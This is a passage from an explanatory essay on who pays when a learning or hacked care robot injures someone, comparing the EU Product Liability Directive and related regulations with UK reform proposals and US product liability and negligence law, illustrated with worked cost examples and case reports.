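Member states may also abolish the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland does not allow the defence, and its draft law would not introduce it. If Mrs Weber lived in Helsinki, the maker would have to pay even for an undiscoverable defect.

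### Proof that only the maker holds

The maker holds most of the robot's training data, test results and logs, and Mrs Weber may not know what to ask for. Under the directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the maker to compile the material in a form she can understand.

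Courts must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of harm she suffered. The recitals include rules that require a product to keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes.

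A robot that drives through a closed door is much like the exploding bottle. One that takes a corner too fast is less obvious, since the maker can say that it was working as designed. In that case, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, Mrs Weber only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. She doesn't have to explain how the learned policy works. The same rule applies to proving that the defect caused her injury, and the maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

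Their practical value is easiest to see in money. Suppose an expert report costs €15,000 whether she wins or loses, and she would have a 25 per cent chance of winning under the ordinary standard of proof. On average she would recover €10,000, which is less than the report costs, so it would be rational not to sue. If the presumptions raise her chance to 60 per cent, she can expect €24,000 and the claim is worth bringing. (This leaves out lawyers' fees, which would make weak claims even less attractive.)

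Germany's new law helps her when a robot's parts come from many firms. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order disclosure from outsiders to the lawsuit, including suppliers and software providers. The firm that runs the robot's planner on its servers might therefore have to produce its records. But outsiders may refuse in order to protect their trade secrets, and their failure to disclose does not create a presumption against the maker. An independent expert can also examine source code or training data without the other side seeing it, at least initially.

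### The intruder and the unrepaired flaw

In the second version, the maker is still liable in full for a defective product, even though another person committed the crime. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act does not reduce that liability. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Mrs Weber still has to establish that the flaw made the robot defective. This should be straightforward if any stranger within wireless range could steer the robot. The maker knew about the flaw, so it cannot rely on the state-of-the-art defence.

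Mrs Weber's case is harder if the maker released an update that would have fixed the flaw and the care home never installed it. The recitals exempt a maker from liability for missing updates when the owner fails to install one. But that exemption is part of a rule about defects that arise after sale. If the robot already had the flaw when it was sold, Mrs Weber can rely on that original defect and treat the care home's failure as another act by a third party. This seems the better reading, but courts have not yet decided the question.

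| What let the intruder in | Is the maker likely to be liable? |
|---|---|
| A flaw present at sale, with no repair released | Yes |
| A flaw present at sale, with a repair that the care home ignored | Probably, though the maker can cite the recital |
| A flaw that came with one of the maker's later updates | Yes, unless the care home ignored a repair, which makes it less certain |
| A new attack on protection that was adequate at sale, where the care home ignored an update against it | Probably not |
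| A password stolen from another website | Probably not, unless the login was itself less safe than the public may expect |

Mrs Weber could lose part of her compensation only if she, or someone she is responsible for, was negligent. A resident is not responsible for the care home's software. A man who ignored the updates for his own household robot would be more likely to lose part of his compensation.

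The directive does not give a right to compensation for privacy violations alone. If an intruder gained access to the camera on a European family's vacuum cleaner, as happened to Daniel Swenson's family in Minnesota, the family would have to use data protection law or other national rules. They could claim under the directive if the experience caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

### Rules for makers before anyone is hurt

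Liability law applies after an injury, while two EU regulations set duties beforehand. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", whose control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. If the care robot's defined task included a top speed in corridors, learning to exceed it would breach the first requirement.

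The regulation also requires protection against accidental and intentional corruption. Machines must collect evidence of interventions in safety-relevant software and hardware. They must keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Because breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect, leaving out these records could count against a maker in court. This is sensible, since a maker could otherwise benefit from recording nothing.

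The second regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements. Its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due no later than 14 days after a remedy is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within one month.

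If the care robot's maker learns that intruders are using the flaw, its early warning is due within 24 hours. A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated does not trigger this duty, because nobody is exploiting it yet. Olivier Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on his own Unitree robots, for example, would not have triggered it. The maker could therefore know of the flaw for months before the intruder strikes, report nothing and miss no reporting deadline.

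The act's main requirements, which include handling vulnerabilities and providing security updates, apply only from 11 December 2027, ten months after the care home bought its robot. The Product Liability Directive does not require the maker to supply updates, but it can make the maker pay for injuries that result from not supplying them, which creates much the same incentive.

### The first day, and the countries that are late

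The original directive applied to products that came on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules continued for products from before that date. A robot first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The applicable law depends on when the individual product reached the market, so two identical robots may be subject to different laws.

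A directive also needs national legislation before people can rely on it fully against a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, found the following:

| Stage | Number of member states |
|---|---|
| Finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) | 3 |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps, no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany published its act on 27 October, so at least four countries have now done so. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. A resident injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to argue that the judge should interpret the old national law in line with the new directive, which is a slower and less certain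 way to get the same compensation.

The final national laws may also differ more than the directive was meant to allow. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing the burden of proof, and that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

### Britain: old rules for robots, a special scheme for cars

If Mrs Weber lived in Liverpool, she would rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also imposes strict liability for defective products. The act implements the earlier European directive and lacks the new directive's presumptions. It gives the maker a defence if the defect did not exist when the maker supplied the product. In the learning version, the maker would say that the robot became dangerous months later. Mrs Weber would reply that the robot had the ability to learn dangerous habits from the first day. Her reply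 seems right to me, but she would have to win that argument, whereas the new directive largely settles it in her favour.

In principle, she would be better off in Belfast, because Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive under the post-Brexit arrangements. However, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found no reports of significant progress there as of September.

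Reform is under discussion for the rest of the United Kingdom. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission's *Product liability* proposes including software and AI systems in the definition of a product. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, but Parliament would have to act on them before the law changed.

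The most original proposal concerns cases in which proof is exceptionally difficult. As Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) explains it, the maker would have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect. Suppose the claim is worth £40,000 and rebutting the presumption would cost the maker £5,000. Accepting costs £20,000. If the maker has a probability p of succeeding, fighting costs on average

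£5,000 + (1 − p) × £40,000

This is less than £20,000 only if p is above 62.5 per cent. A maker with good records and a sound robot would fight the claim, while one that cannot explain its robot would tend to pay half. The proposal so rewards makers for being able to explain what happened, but an injured person with a good claim might receive only half of what she lost.

Britain has gone further for vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The act's main scheme is not yet in force, but in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

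Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer first compensates the victim of an accident involving a self-driving vehicle, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out why the software swerved. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. If the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer may be able to refuse the owner's own claim or recover money from the owner.

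A takeover fits this scheme less well. The 2018 act applies when a vehicle is driving itself, which it originally defined as operating in a mode where no individual is controlling it. An insurer could argue that a car steered by an intruder was not driving itself, and the victim would then have to claim under the ordinary motor insurance rules. The intruder could face prosecution, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to interfere with a motor vehicle in an obviously dangerous way.

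None of this covers a robot in a care home. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" for insecure products in general. Nobody yet knows whether this will lead to a right to compensation.

### The United States: defects, negligence and a criminal in between

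American product liability is mostly state law, so Mrs Weber's chances would depend partly on where she lived. She could argue that the robot had a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. A robot that learned as its designers intended has no manufacturing defect, so she would probably claim a design defect. In many states she would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as a speed limit that learning cannot change. This would be easy if the robot had learned to hurry, but hard if the only alternative were a robot that doesn't learn and is much less useful.

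She could also sue for negligence, which requires proof that the maker failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose repairing the flaw in 5,000 care robots would cost $100,000, and without the repair there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that causes $10 million in injuries. The expected loss is $200,000, so the maker should have repaired the robots. This result depends on the estimate of P, which is very uncertain for attacks that have hardly ever happened.

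The maker would reply that the intruder's crime was an intervening cause. American courts often accept that an unforeseeable crime breaks the connection between a company's carelessness and the injury. However, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is what made the company's conduct careless. Leaving a published flaw unrepaired is careless because somebody may use it, so the crime should not protect the maker in Mrs Weber's case. It might if the intruder had used a method that no one in the field had thought of.

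An owner whose machine is hackable but unharmed has a much weaker legal case. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, with his agreement. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In *Flynn v. FCA US LLC*, owners sued the company and the supplier of the entertainment system, arguing that they had paid too much for cars with a security defect. None claimed that a criminal had hacked their car.

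The Jeep owners lost in 2022, after seven years, when the federal appeals court in Chicago held that they lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury required to sue in federal court. The manufacturers had disputed the factual basis of the owners' claim that they overpaid, and the owners responded with allegations instead of evidence. The court therefore never decided whether the Jeeps were defective, and it did not rule out that overpaying for a hackable machine could count as an injury. European owners would do no better under the new directive, which excludes purely financial losses and damage to the defective product itself.

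Flynn would not block Mrs Weber's claim, because a broken hip is a concrete injury. *Benavides v. Tesla* is more relevant to her. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury held the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, responsible for the other two-thirds. Tesla said it would appeal.

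Lawsuits over humanoids are only beginning. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Because this is an employment case, it will not decide who pays an injured person, but an injured person's lawyer would want to see internal warnings of this kind.

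### The makers' objection and the victims' objection

Makers object that open-ended liability deters useful machines. The care home's robot may spare the staff many back injuries, yet the maker still has to pay if it breaks someone's hip. This is less unfair because the care home pays for the prevention of those injuries when it buys the robot. A robot that prevents much more harm than it causes should normally earn its maker enough to cover its accidents.

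Uncertainty is the more serious problem. If a fleet of 5,000 robots causes ten injuries a year at €40,000 each, liability costs €80 per robot. An insurer that doesn't know how often the robots will injure people may charge as if there were a hundred injuries, or €800 per robot. A large company can afford this, but a start-up with a safer design might not be able to. The directive forbids a ceiling on damages, so the maker can't limit the uncertainty that way, but it can reduce the uncertainty by testing the robots or by stopping them from learning after sale.

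Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) describes the defences in the British act as designed not to inhibit innovation. It also gives the argument for strict liability, which is that manufacturers can usually absorb losses better than consumers by insuring themselves or raising prices slightly. In Mrs Weber's case, the manufacturer could spread the cost of her hip injury over 5,000 customers, which she cannot do.

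Injured people object that a right to compensation is worth little when the maker holds the evidence. In the Tesla case, the company said it could not find key data from the crash, and an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. American courts give claimants broad access to an opponent's documents, so the problem is likely to be worse in countries whose courts do not. In Britain, the Law Commission notes that there are few reported cases under the 1987 act and that they suggest significant difficulties in proving defect and causation.

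The victims have the stronger case on evidence, since a maker can keep good records far more cheaply than an injured person can reconstruct them. Neither side has much data about robots to support its position on the amount of liability. The European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance. By then, Finland's decision not to allow the state-of-the-art defence may offer a useful comparison with its neighbours.
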